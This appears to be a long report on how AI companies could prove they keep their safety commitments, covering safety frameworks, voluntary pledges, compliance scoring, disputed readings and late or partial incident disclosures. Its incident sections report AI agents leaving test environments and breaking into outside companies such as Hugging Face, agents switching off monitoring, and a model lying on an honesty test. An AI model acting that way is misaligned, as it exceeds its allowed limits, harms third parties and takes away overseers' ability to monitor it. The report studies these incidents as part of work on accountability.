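# How AI companies could prove that they keep their safety commitments

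## What AI companies have promised and who needs proof

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about how it will test, secure, use or withhold its models. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, have made increasingly detailed promises since 2023, first in joint statements with governments and later in long documents of their own. Most of the promises are voluntary, and most concern what happens inside the company, such as which tests the staff ran on an unreleased model, who could copy its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), and whether anyone held back a release when a test result called for it. Outsiders and most of the company's own employees see little of this. Proving that a company keeps its commitments means giving these people evidence that they can check themselves, or that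 someone they have reason to trust has checked for them.

### What a safety framework contains

Most of these promises are now in safety frameworks, which are company documents that set risk thresholds and name the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes: chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and people losing control of an AI system.

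Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers the company's Claude models, took effect on 8 July 2026. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. For such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include classifiers (separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers), exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and "a number of noteworthy security controls". The threshold is worded more loosely than an outsider might expect, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model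 has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out two capability levels in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and it must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

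### From joint pledges to company frameworks

AGORA's archived copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, names the seven companies that announced voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, in house and with outsiders. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward people who report flaws, make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments about particular models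 covered only those more powerful than any then released. The list has no thresholds, no condition under which a company must hold a model back, and no arrangement for anyone to check the companies' conduct.

AI companies first included risk thresholds in their joint promises on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's list of the sixteen signatories includes Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that threshold.

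The Seoul text is much weaker on proof. The signatories promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved.

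The frameworks themselves were also changing. By late 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, with the largest change in February 2026. Until then it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the rewrite as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is true but gives nobody a commitment to check.

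Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research. The company considers it met if, for example, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus, based on what it expects from future models. The accompanying measures include a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. Such logs would be a good basis for proving that Anthropic keeps its commitments if outsiders could see them and had reason to believe them.

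OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to staff use to public release. A Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies are part of OpenAI's own structure.

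### Compliance, adequacy and the company's word

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, which means that a company did what its commitment says, from adequacy, which means that doing so would be enough to keep the risk acceptable. Their proposals cover only compliance. A company can comply fully with a commitment that is too weak, and it can also miss a commitment with little harm done. For example, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in October 2024, it reported, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.

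Anthropic's policy shows how wide the gap between compliance and adequacy can be. At the AI-research threshold, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's own security plan at that threshold is to fund and complete ambitious research projects. It could comply by completing them all and still lack the strong argument. Compliance is easier to prove because it depends on what happened. Adequacy also depends on how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards would hold, which no record of the company's conduct can show.

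Much of the public evidence on compliance consists of self-reports, which are a company's own statements about its conduct that no outsider has checked against the underlying evidence. For instance, Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* in October 2026 that it had reached a goal ahead of schedule. The goal was to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that does at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic set the goal, built the system, made the comparison and announced the result. The result may well be true, but a reader who doubts it needs a verifiable record, meaning one whose origin, date and integrity somebody else can check without trusting the company. Here that might be the full list of successful attacks from both sources, stored so that Anthropic could not have changed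 it after seeing the result. A reviewer could then repeat the comparison.

### Who needs proof, and what they would do with it

An employee who works on one product usually can't see the safety tests on another. Homewood and colleagues list such employees, along with senior managers and board members, among the people who may not know whether colleagues follow the company's framework. They have to decide whether to stay, object or leave. Anthropic has a policy that lets staff report breaches of its framework and forbids retaliation, and in 2026 it added a way to ask informally about a possible violation. Such a channel is more useful to employees who have evidence than to those who only suspect a breach. Job candidates face a similar choice with less information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many of the company's recruits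 joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and they presumably had little besides that reputation to go on.

A regulator has to decide whether to leave a company alone, demand changes or punish it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Without evidence, a government that relies on self-policing cannot tell which companies keep their commitments, and it may not find out until there is an accident.

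Rivals have perhaps the most direct use for proof. A company that holds a model back loses part of its lead, and it will accept that loss more readily if it knows that its competitors are holding back too. An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains commitments that apply only where the company "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same. Unless competitors can show what they do, those commitments may never come into force. Homewood and colleagues point out that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed. A company that does this could weaken its own safeguards because it is mistaken about a rival's.

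Insurers need a basis for pricing the risk of a catastrophe. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurance for frontier AI is hard to offer because no trusted third party provides that basis. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that investors and users also need to know whether promised safeguards exist.

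The public can refuse a product or press for a law. Freedman and Hadfield, who want Congress to license independent verifiers, base their case on events in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield write that people know about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That slightly overstates the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity on its own. It fits the Anthropic case much better, because Anthropic found the break-ins through its own search.

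### Why a company might want proof, and why it might resist

A company that keeps its promises has reasons to prove it. Outside review probably makes the promises easier to keep. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees perform better when they expect an audit, and note that reviewers find lapses that insiders overlook and sometimes hear things that staff never told upper management. That research comes from outside AI, so applying it to AI companies is only a reasonable guess. Proof could also attract customers and encourage rivals to show restraint.

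Amodei describes a related mechanism, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In his account, the mechanism depends on companies' reputations, so without some way to check, a rival could become known for a practice it hasn't adopted.

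Companies also have real reasons to resist disclosure, including trade secrets. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of how fast Anthropic is developing its systems, based on internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic redacted much of it. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The concern about speeding up other developers deserves weight, since a faster race would make the risks worse. But a reader outside the company cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the business.

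Reviewers can also be a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive banking data at Capital One. The count covers third parties of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers cause harm. Homewood and colleagues think that companies can manage the risk by limiting what reviewers see and logging what they read, and that reviews may improve security on balance because they expose weaknesses.

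Reviews are also expensive. Reviewers charge more the longer they stay, staff must sit for interviews, and lawyers must check documents before the company hands them over. Some of these costs are the same whatever the review's scope, so they burden small companies more. Large companies may be more concerned about legal exposure. A regulator, an investor or a plaintiff could use a written finding that a company broke a public promise, and a mistaken finding could hurt the reputation of a company that had done nothing wrong.

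### The case for verifiable claims in 2020

The idea that AI developers need ways to make their claims checkable is older than any of the commitments above. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is an early statement of it. The report has 59 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and grew out of a workshop in April 2019. At that time the promises were ethics principles, which more than 80 AI organisations had published, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a developer acted on them. The report argues that airline passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. For AI, it proposes verifiable claims, without aiming for mathematical certainty. It defines these as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments.

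The report describes ten mechanisms, four of them institutional. In third-party auditing, an outsider gets privileged, secure access to private information and judges whether the developer's claims are accurate. This could let the developer prove its claims without making that information public. Red-team exercises look for flaws by imitating attackers. Bounties pay people to report bias and safety problems. Incident sharing spreads knowledge of what has gone wrong, but the report warns that competitors who exchange sensitive plans may face antitrust problems.

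The software mechanisms are audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning. An audit trail records critical information about how a system was built and used, so that an investigator can, for example, trace the steps that led to an accident. Interpretability research aims to help people understand and scrutinize a system's characteristics. Privacy-preserving methods support promises about personal data with technical safeguards.

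On hardware, the report recommends security features in AI chips that would help substantiate claims about privacy and security, and very precise accounts of the computing power a project uses. It also recommends that governments pay for computing power for academics, because claims about very large systems are hard to test without large machines.

Brundage and colleagues cautioned that some important claims cannot be verified, that the ability to verify claims would not by itself make developers responsible, and that there were not yet established techniques for auditing AI systems. Six years later, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that could rule out significant deception by the company. They placed the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not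 yet feasible.

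## What companies' own reports have shown and missed

### Scoring companies on what they publish

The 2023 White House commitments included no process for checking whether companies kept them, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, tried to check from outside. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed: the original seven, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

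Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The commitment on societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole group discussed the pairs on which they differed. The two agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half, however, so the wording seems to have left a lot to the scorers' judgment.

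The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The averages differ a good deal between groups. The Frontier Model Forum, which appears in the table, is an industry association of frontier AI developers.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
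| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

All six Forum members signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company in that group, scored only 36.7%. So the scores don't show whether the gap comes from signing early, belonging to the Forum, or having more staff to write things down. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains it, because even the companies that signed in September had more than 15 months before the scoring. They suspect that the first companies' usual practices already fit the commitments better.

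The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the highest score was 66.7%. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but with these scores it could not exceed 20.8%.) Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for managing the risk from insiders. The next weakest area was paying outsiders to report flaws, where the average was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero. This is surprising, because a company that pays for such reports has good reason to advertise it. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight of the companies got the points because they made no models of that kind.

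A company can score zero in this scheme because it does nothing or because it publishes nothing, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep a promise without leaving any public evidence. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The 17% therefore probably reflects a lack of disclosure as well as weak security.

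The scores can also be too high, which is at least as serious an error for anyone who wants proof. Each point depends on the company's own documents, so a false statement would earn as much as a true one. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even where the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although it also encrypts its platforms end to end, which stops anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. The scores also cannot show whether a company changed anything because of its promise.

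Some companies had already said they were fulfilling the commitments, but Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed, even when both could look at the same facts. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information, but the researchers gave the point for information sharing only when a company shared more than it disclosed publicly.

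### Wording that allows more than one reading

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered the Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

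In the introduction to its safety report on the model, OpenAI announced that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that can also work on their own over long periods. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. On this reading, the misalignment safeguards are required only if OpenAI finds an ability that it cannot robustly evaluate, so it could in principle release further High models without ever having to apply them.

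Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks breaches of AI companies' safety policies, so this is a critic's account, though the admissions in it come from OpenAI. Two other commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. They may well be right, but there is no independent body that could have settled the question before the release. OpenAI interpreted its own promise, so whether its report of compliance is true depends on whether one accepts that interpretation.

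A company can avoid even an exact limit if it can still choose what the limit applies to. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, though the model had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

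### Disclosure that comes late or leaves things out

In these two cases the companies had published the awkward facts, so outsiders could at least argue about the promise. Google did not at first disclose that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies in May 2026, during a cybersecurity test that a contractor, Irregular, was running. Irregular says it notified the AI companies concerned in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, four months after they happened and about seven weeks after it learned of them. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that Google did so only because the Wall Street Journal had asked.

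Google's reason was that no harm had occurred, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty. It said that the model had stopped each time once it identified the systems as real. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* notes that Google had also informed the three companies and the federal authorities. The people most directly affected therefore knew, which is a serious defence. The comparison with a bug bounty is weaker, because a company that offers a bounty invites people to attack its systems, and these three had not done so.

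The larger problem is that Google decided by itself that there had been no harm and that harm was the right test. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, disagreed with that test. He thought the important fact was that models were going beyond their task and carrying out real attacks, whatever the damage. Someone who wanted to know whether Google's test environments were secure would have wanted the information in July.

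A company can also disclose some incidents and withhold others. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), but told investigators of more than 80. No court has yet tested this claim. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. But if the numbers are right, OpenAI's public reports covered at most about a third of the incidents, and readers could not tell that the list was incomplete.

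### A standard that the company rewrites

A company normally judges itself against the current version of its commitments, so changing them can change the result. Anthropic openly changed its commitments in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The original 2023 policy arranged safeguards in AI Safety Levels. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Even this first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The second version was looser, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards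 if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get that impression.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge. Anthropic argued that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, and it feared that a company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also come to find fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Version 3.0 turned the strongest planned security standard, meant to stop even a state from stealing the weights, into a recommendation to the whole industry.

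Another reason Karnofsky gave was that, under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into a very costly slowdown. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but an outsider cannot confirm that. Any company that measures its own models faces the same pressure, which grows with how much the company would lose by keeping its promise once a model crossed a threshold.

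Anthropic made one of those judgements on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research, roughly the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. The company wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a higher one and turned the duty to make such a case into an industry-wide recommendation.

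Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety, in which case Anthropic will hold back until it does at least as well. Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that either applied.

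Smaller revisions can also make a promise easier to keep while letting the company truthfully report compliance before and after each change. After Anthropic missed its evaluation deadline by three days in 2024, it extended the interval from three months to six, under which the same evaluations would have been early. Its explanation, that the shorter deadline led to rushed work, is plausible. In May 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders from its current security standard, which had previously excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

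Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment rather negatively, and they still think the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they came to believe that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a written promise the company would not follow. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the new policy more harshly but agrees that officially withdrawing a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it. Both arguments assume that Anthropic would not have paused, which is likely but was never tested. To its credit, Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online with a log of changes, so anyone can compare its conduct with the earlier promise as well as the current one.

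### Incidents the company did not know about

Even an honest report will leave out facts the company doesn't have. The best-known example is the incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although the gap in knowledge there lasted only days. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they were active for about two and a half days. The direct damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently related to tests of hacking ability, and that other customers' models and data were unaffected.

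The first public account of the attack came from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the activity had ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and announced this on 21 July. In late August, when outside investigators also reported, OpenAI added that several models had taken part, chiefly an internal research model with reduced safeguards. If the agents had picked a less watchful target, the public might have learned of the attack much later or not at all.

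Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations in incidents going back to April. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody detected the break-ins when they happened. If Anthropic had said in June that its models had never attacked a real company, it would have believed the statement, but the statement would have been false.

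The evidence had been in Anthropic's own records for months before OpenAI's announcement gave the company a reason to search them, so this is a different problem from missing data.

Contractors make the problem worse because they may know things that the AI company does not. Irregular was involved in similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how tests with internet access were supposed to run. Irregular says Google did not learn of the May break-ins until late July. By that account, Google could not have disclosed them earlier, but chose not to once it knew.

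OpenAI had a longer gap. In June 2026 one of its agents got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI did not learn of this until August and reported it in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that June. The access therefore came before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did not know of it when it first told the public about that attack in July.

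More capable agents could widen these gaps. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a company's models can interfere with its monitoring, the company cannot treat a lack of alerts as evidence that nothing happened.

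### What self-reports are still good for

Most public knowledge of these failures comes at least partly from the companies themselves. OpenAI told the public that its agents could disable monitoring. In September it disclosed six more examples of misaligned behaviour and published a new framework for reporting incidents, according to A News. Anthropic announced its three break-ins itself, before any journalist had reported them. In its review of 2024, it also admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This is more worrying than a missed deadline, because testing without these techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

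Even Freedman and Hadfield give both companies credit for disclosing the break-ins. Such admissions are more credible than favourable statements, because a company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it. The company's interpretation of those facts is less credible. For example, a reader can accept the list of lapses in Anthropic's 2024 review without accepting its judgement that every one had posed minimal risk.

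The law gives companies another reason to be truthful. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. A company that expects such a lawsuit will have its lawyers check what it publishes, which probably makes false statements of plain fact rarer. These checks may do little to reduce vague statements, since a claim of "strict controls" is hard to disprove.

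Legal risk can also discourage disclosure. California's attorney general cites OpenAI's own report about the disabled monitoring against the company. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded more information from it, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The states had good reason to ask, but another company could conclude that it is safer to write less down and publish as little as the law permits. A legal duty to report certain incidents would weaken that incentive, because staying silent would also be risky.

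Self-reports are also fast, and they can lead other companies to look for the same problem. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to do so without a regulator's order and within about ten days, sooner than most outside reviews could begin.

A published statement also records the company's position on a given date. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex could make their case because OpenAI had put its reading of the framework in writing. If a document or a former employee later contradicts a self-report, outsiders can use the contradiction as evidence, which they couldn't do if the company had said nothing.

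The most useful self-reports are easy for outsiders to check. Wang and colleagues single out a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions that it says fulfil them. They add that the page does not establish that Anthropic meets their standard or the White House's. An outside reviewer could still use it to ask for the records behind each entry.

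## Turning a promise into claims that can be checked

Before a reviewer can test whether a company kept a promise, someone has to define what would count as breaking it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a form that many promises take. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. In the primer's example, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. This promise is sensible, but two honest people could disagree about whether a company had kept it, because the wording doesn't specify what counts as easy or who decides what the model can do.

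A claim is narrower than the commitment it follows from. It is a single statement that is either true or false and that someone can test against evidence. Homewood and colleagues describe a similar process, in which a reviewer turns a safety framework into a list of specific controls and checks whether the company has implemented each one.

### What a checkable claim contains

A checkable claim needs to specify the system it covers, the required action, what triggers that action, the deadline, the person responsible, and the evidence that would show the claim is false.

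A claim needs the most care in identifying the system it covers, since a company can escape almost any promise by deciding that it covered some other model, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model from its honesty limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI writes that its risk process covers models it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. An outsider who learned that staff were using an unreleased model could not tell from those words whether the process applied to it.

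For the trigger, it helps to distinguish reliability from validity, as Kasirzadeh (2024) does in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, borrowing both terms from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it reflects the thing it is meant to measure. A count of the computing operations used in training is fairly reliable, because two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same number, but it is much less clear that the count is a valid measure of danger. Kasirzadeh criticises the first version of Anthropic's framework for its open-ended risk levels, and the safety frameworks' numerical thresholds for lacking rigorous justification.

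An exact deadline makes small failures visible. Anthropic could report its three-day lapse in 2024 only because its policy set an exact limit. Naming the person responsible for a review keeps a company from saying it reviewed the results when several people each thought somebody else had. A statement isn't yet a claim if nobody can describe evidence that would show it false, as with a promise of "strict controls".

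### An invented example

A hypothetical AI developer promises that staff will not use any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the company has finished its dangerous-capability tests and a safety officer has signed off. Operations are the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training, and the tests look for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In one quarter, one of the developer's models exceeds the threshold, and staff later open 10,000 sessions with it. The developer announces that it kept its promise.

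Even this promise, which is far more exact than most real ones, has gaps. The testers are staff and have to use the model to test it, so on a literal reading the developer cannot keep its promise. The claims must exempt test sessions, but only for listed people and listed tests, or anyone could describe ordinary work as testing.

The promise also needs a rule for counting operations across training runs. Suppose the invented developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later trains it further with another 3 × 10^25. Neither run passes the threshold, but the model has had 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. A checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) taken at 9.9 × 10^25 operations is also below the threshold, but it is probably almost as capable as one taken just above it. The developer may let staff use that checkpoint, but readers of the promise should know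 this.

The promise also doesn't require the model to pass the tests, so an officer who signs underneath alarming results has still kept it. This is a weakness in the promise's adequacy, but a reviewer shouldn't quietly fix it when rewriting the promise as claims, because the claims have to follow from what the company said.

With those points settled, the invented developer's announcement comes down to five claims.

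| Claim by the invented developer | What would show it false |
|---|---|
| Every run was counted, and only one model passed 10^26 operations | A run missing from the list, or a total that leaves out earlier training |
| The tests came first | A listed test with no result, or with a result later than the signature |
| The tested model is the one staff used | A session that ran on a different checkpoint |
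| The signature is real | Evidence that someone else signed, or changed the date |
| No session came earlier | A single staff session, other than a test, before the signature |

The developer has kept its promise only if all five claims are true. If the claims were independent and a reviewer were 95% confident of each, she would be only about 77% confident that it had (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). In practice the claims aren't independent, because a reviewer who catches the developer changing a date will also trust its list of training runs less.

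### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about whether an event happened, such as whether the testers ran a test or the officer signed. Records are the best way to check these claims, because one authentic record with a trustworthy date is enough.

Other claims are that something did not happen. The invented developer, for example, claims that it had no other run above the threshold and that no session came before the signature. Records can settle such claims only if they are complete, and even a large number of good records proves little. Suppose staff opened one extra session too early and the log includes it. A reviewer who reads 300 of the 10,001 entries at random has only a 3% chance of seeing it. She can do much better by sorting the log by time and looking at the earliest entry. But if the early session ran on a machine that keeps no log, she could read all 10,000 remaining entries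 and find nothing wrong.

The claim that staff used the tested model combines both kinds. Checking that one session used the tested model means checking a single event, while checking that every session did requires a complete list of sessions.

A company may also claim that a judgement was reasonable, for example that its tests were hard enough. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluations assume that the developer has thought of the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good proxies for the real ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The paper argues that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, and that regulators should require developers to state and defend them openly. Records can show what the invented safety officer read, which objections she heard and how long she took, but another expert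 could see all of that and still think she was wrong to sign.

Finally, a company may claim that it will do something in the future, such as delay a model if the safeguards aren't ready. No record can show on the day of the promise whether the company will keep it. The company's past conduct is some evidence, but it is weak if keeping a promise has never required a significant sacrifice. But a developer can turn part of such a promise into a claim about the present. The invented developer could install a lock on its servers that refuses to load any model above the threshold without a signature. A reviewer could try to bypass it today, although the developer could still remove the lock next month.

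### What behavioural tests can establish

The claims about the invented developer concern people and files, but governments and the public usually care more about the model. Most evidence about models comes from behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model questions or tasks and study what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests cannot support the most consequential claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. Their central argument is that a model hiding an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

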